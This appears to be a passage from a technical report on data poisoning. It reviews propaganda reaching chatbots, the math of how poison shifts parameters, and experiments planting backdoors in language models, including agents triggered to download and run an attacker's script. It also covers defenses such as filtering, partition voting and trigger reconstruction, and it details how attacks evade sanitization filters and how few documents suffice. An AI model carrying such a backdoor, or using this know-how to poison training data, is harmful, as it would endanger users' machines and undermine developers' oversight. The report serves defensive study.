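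Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They tested four chatbots with 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims, running each prompt in four separate sessions in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claims and 8% cited Pravda sites, usually while casting doubt on them. Almost all the citations came in response to prompts about obscure stories that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers attribute this to "data voids", topics on which a search finds little reliable material. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts and for counting claims that a chatbot had flagged as false.

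Their study is small and in English only. It also can't show what the models learned in training, because the chatbots could search. A campaign could create a data void on purpose by inventing a story that nobody else covers.

DFRLab came closer to answering that question by using a model without web search. It gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. The model reproduced a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. This is strong evidence that the model was trained on the text, though perhaps on another site's copy. DFRLab could not usefully test for Pravda, because most of the network's articles are newer than the model's training data. DFRLab's claim that propaganda has already compromised training data is therefore well supported for RT but not for Pravda.

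A chatbot's operator can block a site from the chatbot's search results at once, but if the model has learned the site's material in training, DFRLab argues that the only fix is to retrain it.

### Checks on collected data

*AI Data Security* (2025) covers many of the available checks. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

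To stop split-view poisoning, a dataset's maintainers publish a cryptographic hash for every image, and the downloader discards any image that no longer matches. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and any change to the file gives a different code. This check also discards good data, because websites often resize or recompress pictures. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M again in 2023, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their old hashes. A perceptual hash tolerates such small changes, but an attacker can design an image to match it.

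A hash can't help if the image was already poisoned when the hash was computed. A Nightshade image that the artist altered before posting will pass the check, as will a poisoned image from a domain that the attacker bought before the maintainers indexed it. Hashes also help only if users check them. Two of the older face datasets came with hashes, but most of the popular download scripts didn't check them.

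**Randomised or delayed snapshots.** Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so an attacker would not know when to edit. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles from a single malicious edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections trusted moderators make in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the review window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

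A delay makes the data slightly older and requires moderators whom the publisher trusts, and Common Crawl has no moderators. A delay also fails against edits that look correct to a human reader, and it works less well for articles that get little attention and for small languages. The mail provider can similarly wait a few days before training on users' spam reports, which gives it time to find and exclude reports from hijacked accounts.

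The NSA guidance recommends keeping a signed log of where each item came from and every later change, in a database that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. If developers discover a poisoned page, the log helps them find everything else from that source. It also exposes tampering after collection. Keeping the log takes storage and discipline, since every permanent change to an item needs a new entry. The log doesn't show whether a page was truthful in the first place, so it won't identify a Pravda article as propaganda.

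Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, limits how often a model sees the same article. This matters for networks that mostly republish other people's work. Common Crawl had archived the RT article at least 17 times in 2023, and DFRLab thinks this is probably why the model could recite it. FineWeb's makers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Li and colleagues found 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb and calculate that deduplicating the whole corpus would leave 58 million.

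Deduplicating a dataset by comparing every document with every other takes a lot of computing. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that marked a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences had appeared before. They used it to prepare data for a model covering 34 European languages, but they had too much English data to run it on that part. Deduplication also leaves one copy of each text, and an attacker can get around it by rewording or translating each copy.

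**Quality filtering.** Bergmanis and colleagues removed blacklisted websites, documents under 50 words and text with unusual proportions of punctuation, capitals or digits. These rules catch a lot of spam, but they catch a false article in ordinary prose only if its site is already on the blacklist. The remaining Russian text still contained propaganda, so the team used software to group it by topic and deleted groups with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, probably including honest writing on those subjects, which could leave the model with fewer reliable documents to counter any false claims that got through. Statistical tests for poison can catch some attacks that fixed rules miss.

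**Limits per source.** A developer can cap the number of pages from one website, much as the mail provider can cap reports from one user. A cap of 10,000 pages would remove three-quarters of the 40,000 Pravda pages in DFRLab's count. It would also cut pages from large, useful sites unless the developer exempted them, and attackers would then have a reason to target the exempt sites. A campaign can avoid the cap by spreading its articles over many domains. The NSA guidance suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, but 150 sites run by one organiser would look like broad agreement. The developer would have to find out which sites share an organiser before counting them.

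### Do public campaigns reach commercial models?

TechRadar doubts that they have much effect, because AI companies filter and review their data long before training. DFRLab's results give this some support. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News, but DFRLab could not get the Llama model to reproduce any of its articles. Common Crawl also saved many pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, but these were empty because their text loaded with JavaScript, which the crawler does not run. Neither case proves that the model learned nothing, because a model can pick up claims from a text without being able to reproduce it.

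An attacker may need very few documents. In experiments by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, about 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A filter that removed 99% of the 40,000 Pravda pages would still leave 400. But the models in those experiments learned to produce gibberish after a rare trigger, and ordinary web pages contain little that would counteract this, whereas a great deal of accurate reporting contradicts a false claim about the war in Ukraine. The low count is therefore more reason to worry about hidden backdoors, or about subjects and languages with little other text, than about a campaign changing how a model generally describes a well-covered war.

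The NSA guidance advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now. The mail provider does not crawl the web, but it inherits whatever its model's developer collected. The guidance advises companies in this position to seek the developer's assurance that the training data contained no known compromised data. That assurance does not cover poison that nobody has found. The provider will learn more by asking which crawls the developer used, how it removed duplicates across them and whether it can trace a given document to its source.

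## How poison changes a model and how much of it is needed

Getting a document into a training set does not let an attacker decide what the model learns from it. Training fits the model to the attacker's documents and everyone else's together. Researchers therefore describe poisoning as an optimisation problem with two levels:

Attacker: choose the poison to maximise A(θ*)

Learner: θ* = argmin over θ of [ Σ ℓ(clean examples; θ) + Σ ℓ(poison; θ) ]

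Here θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for the loss on one example. The quantity A measures how well the trained model serves the attacker, for example by the share of spam containing a certain phrase that gets through the filter. The learner's line describes ordinary training. The attacker's line depends on it because each candidate set of poison produces a different trained model.

For a small model, an attacker can use calculus to work out how the trained model would respond to a slight change in a poisoned example. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov did this in 2012 for support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. They moved the poisoned example step by step in the direction that caused more errors. With a large language model, testing one set of poison can require a whole pretraining run, so researchers who play the attacker mostly design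 the poison by judgement and check afterwards whether it worked.

Backdoors in neural networks became a research subject with *BadNets*, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published in 2017. Their network classified street signs normally, but it classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. The backdoor partly survived when the researchers retrained the network for another task, and the sticker still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

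### How far a little poison moves the parameters

Suppose that a share ε of the training data is poison. If C(θ) is the average loss on the clean data and P(θ) the average loss on the poison, training minimises

L(θ) = (1 − ε)·C(θ) + ε·P(θ)

Let θ₀ be the parameters that training would find without the poison. At that point the clean loss is at its lowest, so its gradient, the slope in every direction, is zero: ∇C(θ₀) = 0. Adding the poison moves the minimum by some small amount δ. Close to θ₀, the clean gradient is about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It measures how sharply the clean loss curves upwards in each direction. The gradient of the poison's loss is still about ∇P(θ₀). The two must cancel at the new minimum:

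(1 − ε)·Hδ + ε·∇P(θ₀) ≈ 0

Since δ is itself about as small as ε, the product εHδ is negligible. That leaves

δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · [ ∇P(θ₀) − ∇C(θ₀) ]

The last term is zero at θ₀, but including it shows that poison moves the model only where its gradient differs from that of the clean data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves the formula for smooth losses, provided the clean loss curves upwards in every direction.

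Suppose a filter has a single parameter θ, the amount that an odd phrase adds to a message's score for being legitimate. In clean mail the phrase doesn't indicate whether a message is legitimate, so the best value is 0 and the clean loss is ½hθ², where h is the share of clean messages that contain the phrase. All the poisoned messages contain it, and their loss is ½(θ − 4)², which is lowest at θ = 4. At θ = 0 the poison's gradient is −4 and the Hessian is h, so the formula gives δ = 4ε/h, and the shift is larger when the phrase is rarer in clean mail. If every clean message contains the phrase, 1% poison moves θ to 0.04. If only a tenth of them do, the formula gives 0.4, and the exact answer is 0.37.

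If no clean message contains the phrase, h is 0 and the formula divides by zero. An attacker who plants a backdoor aims for this case by choosing a trigger that ordinary data hardly ever contains. Robinson's word-scoring formula still works here. If 20 planted spam messages contain a word that no other message contains, the word scores 0.98 whether the filter has trained on 2,000 other messages or 2 million, so only the poison count matters. The poison rate matters for "pallet" in the earlier example because 5% of legitimate messages contained that word. In a training set ten times as large, the same 20 planted messages would have raised its score to only 0.04 instead of 0.28.

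A language model is much harder to analyze, because its parameters are shared across many inputs and developers stop training long before the loss reaches a true minimum. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters.

### Training 72 poisoned models

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models look safer under that assumption because developers train them on more text, so an attacker would have to supply more poisoned documents to reach the same share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the training set grew.

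The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each got about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Into each set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each of the eight combinations of model and data size three times per poison count, with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

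The backdoor makes a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document consists of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without first training the model to hold a conversation.

The researchers measured the attack's effect using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably broken text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

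The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them had 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens that the largest model trained on, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion that the smallest model trained on at the standard ratio. The poison rate differed by a factor of about 22, yet the backdoor worked about equally well. It also appeared at similar stages of training, once the models had trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

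The "near-constant" number of documents could still vary with model size. The experiment tested only three counts, so the threshold lies between 100 and 250. If the smallest model needed 120 documents and the largest 240, these runs would not show the difference.

### What raises or lowers the number

To test more conditions with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published its intermediate states. Here the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

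A model processes its training data in batches and adjusts its parameters once per batch. When the researchers put more poisoned examples into the same batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments towards the planted behaviour, so some of the examples in a heavily poisoned batch have no added effect. In another test they used batches made up entirely of poison. Starting from three different points in Pythia's training, the attack reached a high success rate after four such batches, regardless of how much clean text the model had already processed. But each batch held 1,024 examples, so the attack used about 4,000, far more than 250. The number of poisoned examples needed is stable when only the amount of clean data changes, but it can be quite different under another way of training.

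Fine-tuning gave similar results with fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success rate. They also planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success.

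They fitted a formula for the success rate to the results of these runs. Under this formula, increasing the training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. They warn that other formulas would fit the results too. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the parameters, mattered much more than the amount of data. Lowering it to a sixteenth of its value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

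The mail provider fine-tunes its writing assistant on customers' mail. If 50 to 90 messages are enough to poison a set of 100,000, a single sender who writes to a few dozen customers could supply them, but would also have to control the replies, because the assistant learns from what customers write back. A customer with a bulk account could both send the messages and control the replies.

Some backdoors fade with further training on clean data. The success rate fell slowly when the researchers continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more batches. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and draw no rule from this. In fine-tuning, they put all the poison at the start, and the success rate was close to zero after about 100,000 ordinary, harmless examples.

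Souly and colleagues also trained the models against the planted behaviour itself, using German questions that had to be answered in English. This cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples cut it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer who does not know what the backdoor does could not write training data that matches it so closely. The researchers say they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

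### A backdoor in a model that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran that missing test with a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on the user's computer. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so he can decide later what the attack should do.

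The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. All later training used clean data and had three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on example answers, mostly about commands and general questions. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour the better one. The third was reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check.

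Some of the poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the harmful command. Others were ordinary-looking technical prose that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact. The prose worked far better, even though the later training used conversations. The researchers also compared two kinds of trigger: a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, and any file path containing a particular company's name, which can turn up in a user's own request.

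For each of about 1,000 test requests, the agent made 32 attempts. The researchers counted a request as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt contained the harmful command. These are the results for the prose design after all the clean training, averaged over three runs:

| Parameters | Trigger | Success in any of 32 attempts | Lowest and highest run | Success per single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
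| 0.6 billion | ordinary path | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | ordinary path | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | ordinary path | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | rare string | 2.1% | 0.0% to 3.6% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | rare string | 4.0% | 0.3% to 9.4% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | rare string | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% | 1.8% |

Counting a request as a success if any of 32 attempts works makes sense when an agent meets the trigger repeatedly, since the attacker needs only one success. It is a poor measure of the risk in a single encounter. With the rare string, the 4-billion model issued the command in 1.8% of attempts. If every request carried that chance, 32 attempts would succeed on about 44% of requests. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated in certain requests or runs.

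Part of the difference between the two triggers, 92.7% versus 10.5%, may come from the tasks used to test them. The requests with the ordinary path asked for help setting up a machine, and downloading a script is a natural way to do that. For the rare string, the researchers used tasks such as listing files or checking logs, and removed any that involved downloading or installing.

Agents trained without poison never issued the command. Without the trigger, poisoned agents issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string tasks. The controls did not include setup requests with another company's path, so they do not show how specific the ordinary trigger is. On general benchmarks, the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the clean ones.

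A poison rate of 0.1% is a great deal of text, about 500,000 documents of 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, with one run for each setting. With the rare string, after all the clean training, they found:

| Poisoned documents | Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate | Success in any of 32 attempts | Success per single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
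| 50,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

With 250 documents, all five runs, across the three sizes and both triggers, gave 0.0%. The paper presents the 1.4% result as evidence that the backdoor persists at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%. The result does show that the backdoor had not vanished, because the behavior never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger. But it rests on about 14 requests in a single run. It is also higher than the result with twenty times as much poison, a difference the researchers attribute to noise.

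### When clean training switches a backdoor off

A few months earlier, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, and clean preference training made it disappear.

One experiment used four open models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, and 4,500 of these taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers poisoned some of these refusal examples by adding a trigger phrase to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of them, or 90 examples, was enough for the model to comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the phrase. The researchers then trained the models on clean pairs of better and worse answers, some with DPO and others with PPO, an older method in which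 a separate reward model learns to score answers and the language model learns to earn high scores. After either method, the attack's success rate was near zero at every model size.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that this training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Their main evidence comes from attacks on both stages. In the PPO experiments, swapping the better and worse answers in 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself. Combined with the fine-tuning poison, it produced a working backdoor in the larger models, though never in the smallest. With DPO, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs gave 92.8% success on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, while poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs gave 100% success. Sanderson and colleagues treat these two poisoning budgets as equal, but the percentages are shares of different datasets and so represent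 different numbers of examples.

These results show that attackers at two stages can help each other, and that testing each stage separately can miss the danger. They are weaker evidence that a backdoor lies dormant after clean training. In the two-stage attacks, the poisoned preference data came straight after the poisoned fine-tuning, so it may have preserved a backdoor that was still active. In a three-stage test with clean DPO in between, poisoning the later PPO stage could not bring the backdoor back. Clean DPO seems to have been mainly responsible for removing it in that test.

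Hu and colleagues found that DPO lowered the success rate of the agent's backdoor only from 92.0% to 91.3%. The two studies differ in at least four ways that might explain this result.

The most important factor is probably what the clean data taught. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, but their clean preference data taught it to be harmless, so every such pair worked against the planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues also used preference data about harmlessness, but none of it dealt with setting up a computer. An earlier study by Zhang and others, as reported by Souly and colleagues, supports this explanation. It planted several backdoors during pretraining. Those that produced gibberish survived fine-tuning and DPO, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

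The amount of poison also differed greatly, with about 500,000 documents in one study and 90 examples in the other. A behaviour learned from half a million varied documents is likely to be harder to train away, although neither study tested this by changing the amount alone. The later training differed in strength too. Sanderson and colleagues used a learning rate for DPO five times as high as Hu and colleagues did, and Hu and colleagues made only about 220 adjustments at that stage.

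The way success was measured explains some of the contrast, but only for the rare string. Sanderson and colleagues judged responses to 250 test requests. With an agent on which 1.8% of single attempts succeed, they would have expected four or five successes, and might well have called that "near zero". With the ordinary path, however, half of all single attempts succeeded, which would not be near zero on any measure.

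Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time, so the mail provider cannot assume that post-training has cleaned its downloaded model. It can be most confident where post-training covered the kind of request that a backdoor would exploit, and least confident where its assistant does something unusual, such as filing attachments by running commands.

### Poison without a trigger

An attacker may want a model to give a false answer to everyone who asks about a subject, without a trigger. Alber and colleagues tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation, and the model produced more harmful medical statements. In one experiment, 2,000 false articles about vaccines made up 1 million of 100 billion tokens and increased harmful output by 4.8%.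 The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks.

That change is small compared with a backdoor that works half the time, but it applies to every user who asks about vaccines. The poison also has to compete with accurate text. In the one-parameter filter, h is above zero because the clean data already contains the phrase, so more clean data should make the model more resistant. Alber and colleagues reason the same way, estimating that poisoning a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 false articles, twenty times as many for twenty times as much text. They did not train such a model, so the proportion remains an assumption.

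### Does only the count matter?

The evidence that attacks need a fixed number of poisoned examples is strong for a narrow class of attacks. Souly and colleagues found this pattern when they poisoned pretraining data to cause gibberish or language switching, and when they poisoned fine-tuning data to cause language switching or harmful answers. In each case the behaviour was simple, the trigger does not normally appear in text, and they measured success soon after the poisoning. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters. Leading commercial models train on trillions of tokens, and no published experiment of this kind has been run at that scale.

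The agent results do not fit a universal number of poisoned documents. In those experiments, 250 documents had no measurable effect, but comparing by document count is slightly unfair. The documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them totalled 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 for 250 documents in the gibberish experiments. The agent run with 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens, is a closer match, and its model produced the command in 0.07% of single attempts. Unlike the gibberish backdoor, the command backdoor also had to persist through three stages of clean training. Either the target behaviour or the extra training could explain the difference.

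Results also varied when the number of poisoned documents was fixed at 50,000: success in at least one of 32 attempts was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the three model sizes. The poisoning rate does not explain this pattern either, since the middle rate gave by far the highest figure. Repeated runs at a poisoning rate of 0.1% differed so widely that chance may be the whole explanation.

Souly and colleagues found that model size made little difference, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models were much easier to attack. In Hu and colleagues' main agent experiments, all models trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison, so the number and proportion of poisoned examples were constant and only model size changed. Souly and colleagues trained larger models on more data, which diluted the poison. They suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset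 that dilution.

Defenders can be fairly confident that a tiny poison rate does not rule out a simple backdoor, and that a larger training set does not dilute one away. Five hundred poisoned documents would be a negligible percentage of any modern corpus. The figure of 250 is not a safety limit, because it would change with the target behaviour, learning rate or document length.

The mail provider can run its own version of the test by fine-tuning the assistant on 10,000 and on 100,000 messages, planting 20, 50 and 100 copies of a harmless marker behaviour in each set, and repeating every run with several random seeds. If the same number of planted messages works about equally well in both sets, their number matters for that behaviour rather than their share of the set. The provider should also report how many attempts each request allowed, since the rate for the agent was 1.8% with one attempt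 and 10.5% with 32.

### Damage to ordinary performance is another question

Halder and colleagues take the poison rate as their main variable. This does not contradict the near-constant count, because they measured how much worse a poisoned model becomes at predicting clean text, not whether a trigger worked. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text with added gibberish or sudden switches into French, then compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of the same model trained without poison. They also used higher poison rates than backdoor studies usually do.

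The parameter formula predicts that this damage grows in proportion to ε². The shift δ is proportional to ε, and because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, a small shift raises it by an amount proportional to δ². In the one-parameter filter, with the phrase in every clean message, 1% poison raises the clean loss by ½ × 0.04² = 0.0008, and 2% raises it by 0.0032, four times as much.

In the trained models, by contrast, the relative increase in perplexity followed a power law, Cεᵃ, in which the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues prove that smooth losses around a well-defined minimum cannot generally produce such an exponent. They then construct a simplified model that can, in which rare examples carry much of the information and a cut-off limits each example's influence on the result. A higher cut-off preserves more of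 the useful rare examples but also gives poison more influence.

In this model, the exponent depends on how much clean data each feature has. In one typical setting, it is 1 when clean data is plentiful and ½ when each feature has only a few clean examples. Cutting the poison rate to a hundredth cuts the damage to a hundredth if the exponent is 1, but only to a tenth if it is ½. Where clean examples are scarce, one poisoned example can dominate a feature, much as 20 messages can dominate a word absent from the spam filter's training data. Applying this model to real language models requires assumptions that the researchers leave for future work to establish.

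A successful backdoor should do almost no damage to a model's performance on clean text. The developer of the mail provider's model could therefore record the expected loss on such text at every stage of training, even if the model runs an attacker's command.

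## Finding poison and limiting its effect

A defender can filter poison out of the training data, train in a way that limits what each example can change, or search the finished model for hidden triggers. The mail provider can do all three for its spam filter, but it can only examine the language model it downloaded, because someone else trained it.

### Filtering out examples that stand apart

Most filters for training data assume that a poisoned example must look different from clean ones to change what a model learns. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) describe the usual procedure in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The defender computes a summary of the whole training set, including any poison, and uses it to give each example an anomaly score. The defender then discards the highest-scoring examples in each class, say the top 5%, and trains on the rest.

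Koh and colleagues tested five such scores. The first is a message's distance from the average of its class. The second measures that distance only along the line between the spam average and the legitimate average. The third measures how badly a preliminary model, trained on all the data, fits the message. The fourth method uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions in which most messages vary, and discards messages that lie far outside them. The fifth score is the distance to a message's fifth-nearest neighbour. Reject On Negative Impact retrains a filter for every message, but these methods do not.

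In 2018, two groups applied the same idea to a neural network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for an input. Suppose an attacker plants messages containing an odd phrase among the legitimate mail used to train a neural spam filter. The network classifies real invoices as legitimate by their general wording but the planted messages by the phrase, so its activations for the two may differ even if the messages look alike to a person.

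Activation clustering, by Chen, Carvalho, Baracaldo and colleagues, starts by training the network on the suspect data. The defender records the last hidden layer's activations for every training example, sorts them by label, compresses them to a few dimensions and splits each label's examples into two clusters. An unusually small, compact cluster may be the poison. To check, the defender trains a new model without that cluster and uses it to classify the cluster's messages. If the model classifies most of them as spam, their "legitimate" labels were probably false.

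Spectral signatures, by Tran, Li and Madry, use the same activations. For each label, the defender subtracts the average activation ā and finds the direction v in which the remaining differences are largest. Example i, with activations aᵢ, then gets the score

score(i) = [ (aᵢ − ā) · v ]²

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains. Suppose that 5% of the messages labelled legitimate are planted and lie 10 units from the others in one direction. They add 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 to the variance in that direction. If the natural variance is about 1, v will point towards the poison. If only 0.05% of the messages are planted, they add about 0.05, and v will probably follow some natural difference instead, such as the one between newsletters and personal letters. Small amounts of poison are therefore hard to find this way.

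Both methods sort examples by label, but the text used to pretrain a language model has no labels. Hu and colleagues point out that a filter has little to detect when the poison is written as ordinary prose and its trigger is an ordinary file path.

### Attacks designed to pass the filters

Koh and colleagues showed that poison need not look unusual. With 3% poison, they raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, despite filters meant to remove unusual data. The older attacks they tried all failed against the same filters, so a defender who tested only those would have thought the filters worked.

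The attacks exploit the way each filter calculates its score. To get past a filter based on neighbour distance, the attacker puts many poisoned messages close together, so each one's nearest neighbours are also poison and the distance is tiny. For filters based on class averages, the attacker keeps every message within the permitted distance and looks for the most harmful position there. To get past the loss filter, the attacker first picks bad parameters that still fit the training data well, then designs poison that has a low loss under those parameters.

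A stronger penalty on complicated models is also an unreliable defence. It reduces the influence of any single example, but Koh and colleagues found that it can make the attack more effective, because the model is less able to fit the few poisoned points.

The attacker had more information than most spammers would, including the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. A person reading the poisoned messages might also find them odd. The 24% figure is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast, but it still shows that passing an outlier filter is poor evidence that data is clean.

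### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Partition aggregation limits the effect of poison without having to find it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k parts using a hash of each example, so that an example's content alone determines its part. It then trains a separate model on each part and classifies every new input by a vote among the models.

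An inserted example goes into one part, so it can change at most one model's vote. Suppose 1,000 models vote on a message, 700 for spam and 300 for legitimate. Each vote that switches reduces the lead of 400 by two, so 200 switches produce a tie. In general, the number of insertions or deletions that cannot change the answer is

r = ⌊ (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2 ⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 otherwise. Here r is 200 if ties count as spam and 199 if they count as legitimate. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one insertion and can affect two parts, so the guarantee covers only about 100 altered examples.

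The provider can calculate r without a clean copy of its data. If the attacker inserted no more than r messages, the vote would have had the same winner without them, though that winner may still be wrong.

The cost is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on three sets of images:

| Training set | Parts | Accuracy of one part's model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions tolerated on at least half the test images |
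|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

For the photographs and traffic signs, using more parts made the guarantee weaker, because the individual models became too inaccurate to agree. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, found a larger drop in accuracy on 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. A single model was right 52.5% of the time, a vote of three 35.9% and a vote of 16 18.3%.

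With 16 parts, the guarantee can cover at most eight poisoned examples, but the vote also reduced the success of some larger attacks. When Wang and Feizi planted 32 images with a large black patch, the backdoor worked on 70.3% of test images with one model and 22.5% with the vote. With 384 planted images, it worked on over 97% with or without the vote. Splitting the data leaves each model with fewer poisoned examples, which helps if there are too few to plant the backdoor.

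Methods of this kind may not get much better. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning* (2022) refines partition aggregation with *Finite Aggregation*, which strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any learning method can withstand. If the conjecture is right, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of that limit.

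The method suits a word-scoring spam filter fairly well, because the filter takes little compute to train and the vote is between only two labels. A provider with a million messages could train 1,000 filters on about 1,000 messages each. Many of these training sets would not contain a rare word such as "pallet", so the filters trained on them would lack some of the evidence that the full filter uses.

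Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data is much less suited to large language models. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and a guarantee against 250 insertions requires at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used for their largest model into 500 parts would leave each model with 520 million, less than a tenth of their smallest training set. The models would also write different replies to the same letter, so there would be no fixed set of answers to count. They could vote on each token, but then every model would have to run for every token, and the guarantee would have to hold at each step. Differential privacy also bounds the influence of individual examples, and it works with a single model.

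### Reconstructing a trigger

After training, a defender can search the model for an input that activates a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, published by Wang, Yao and colleagues in 2019, does this for image classifiers. For each label, it finds the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to almost any image. If the pattern for one label is far smaller than the others, it may be a planted trigger.

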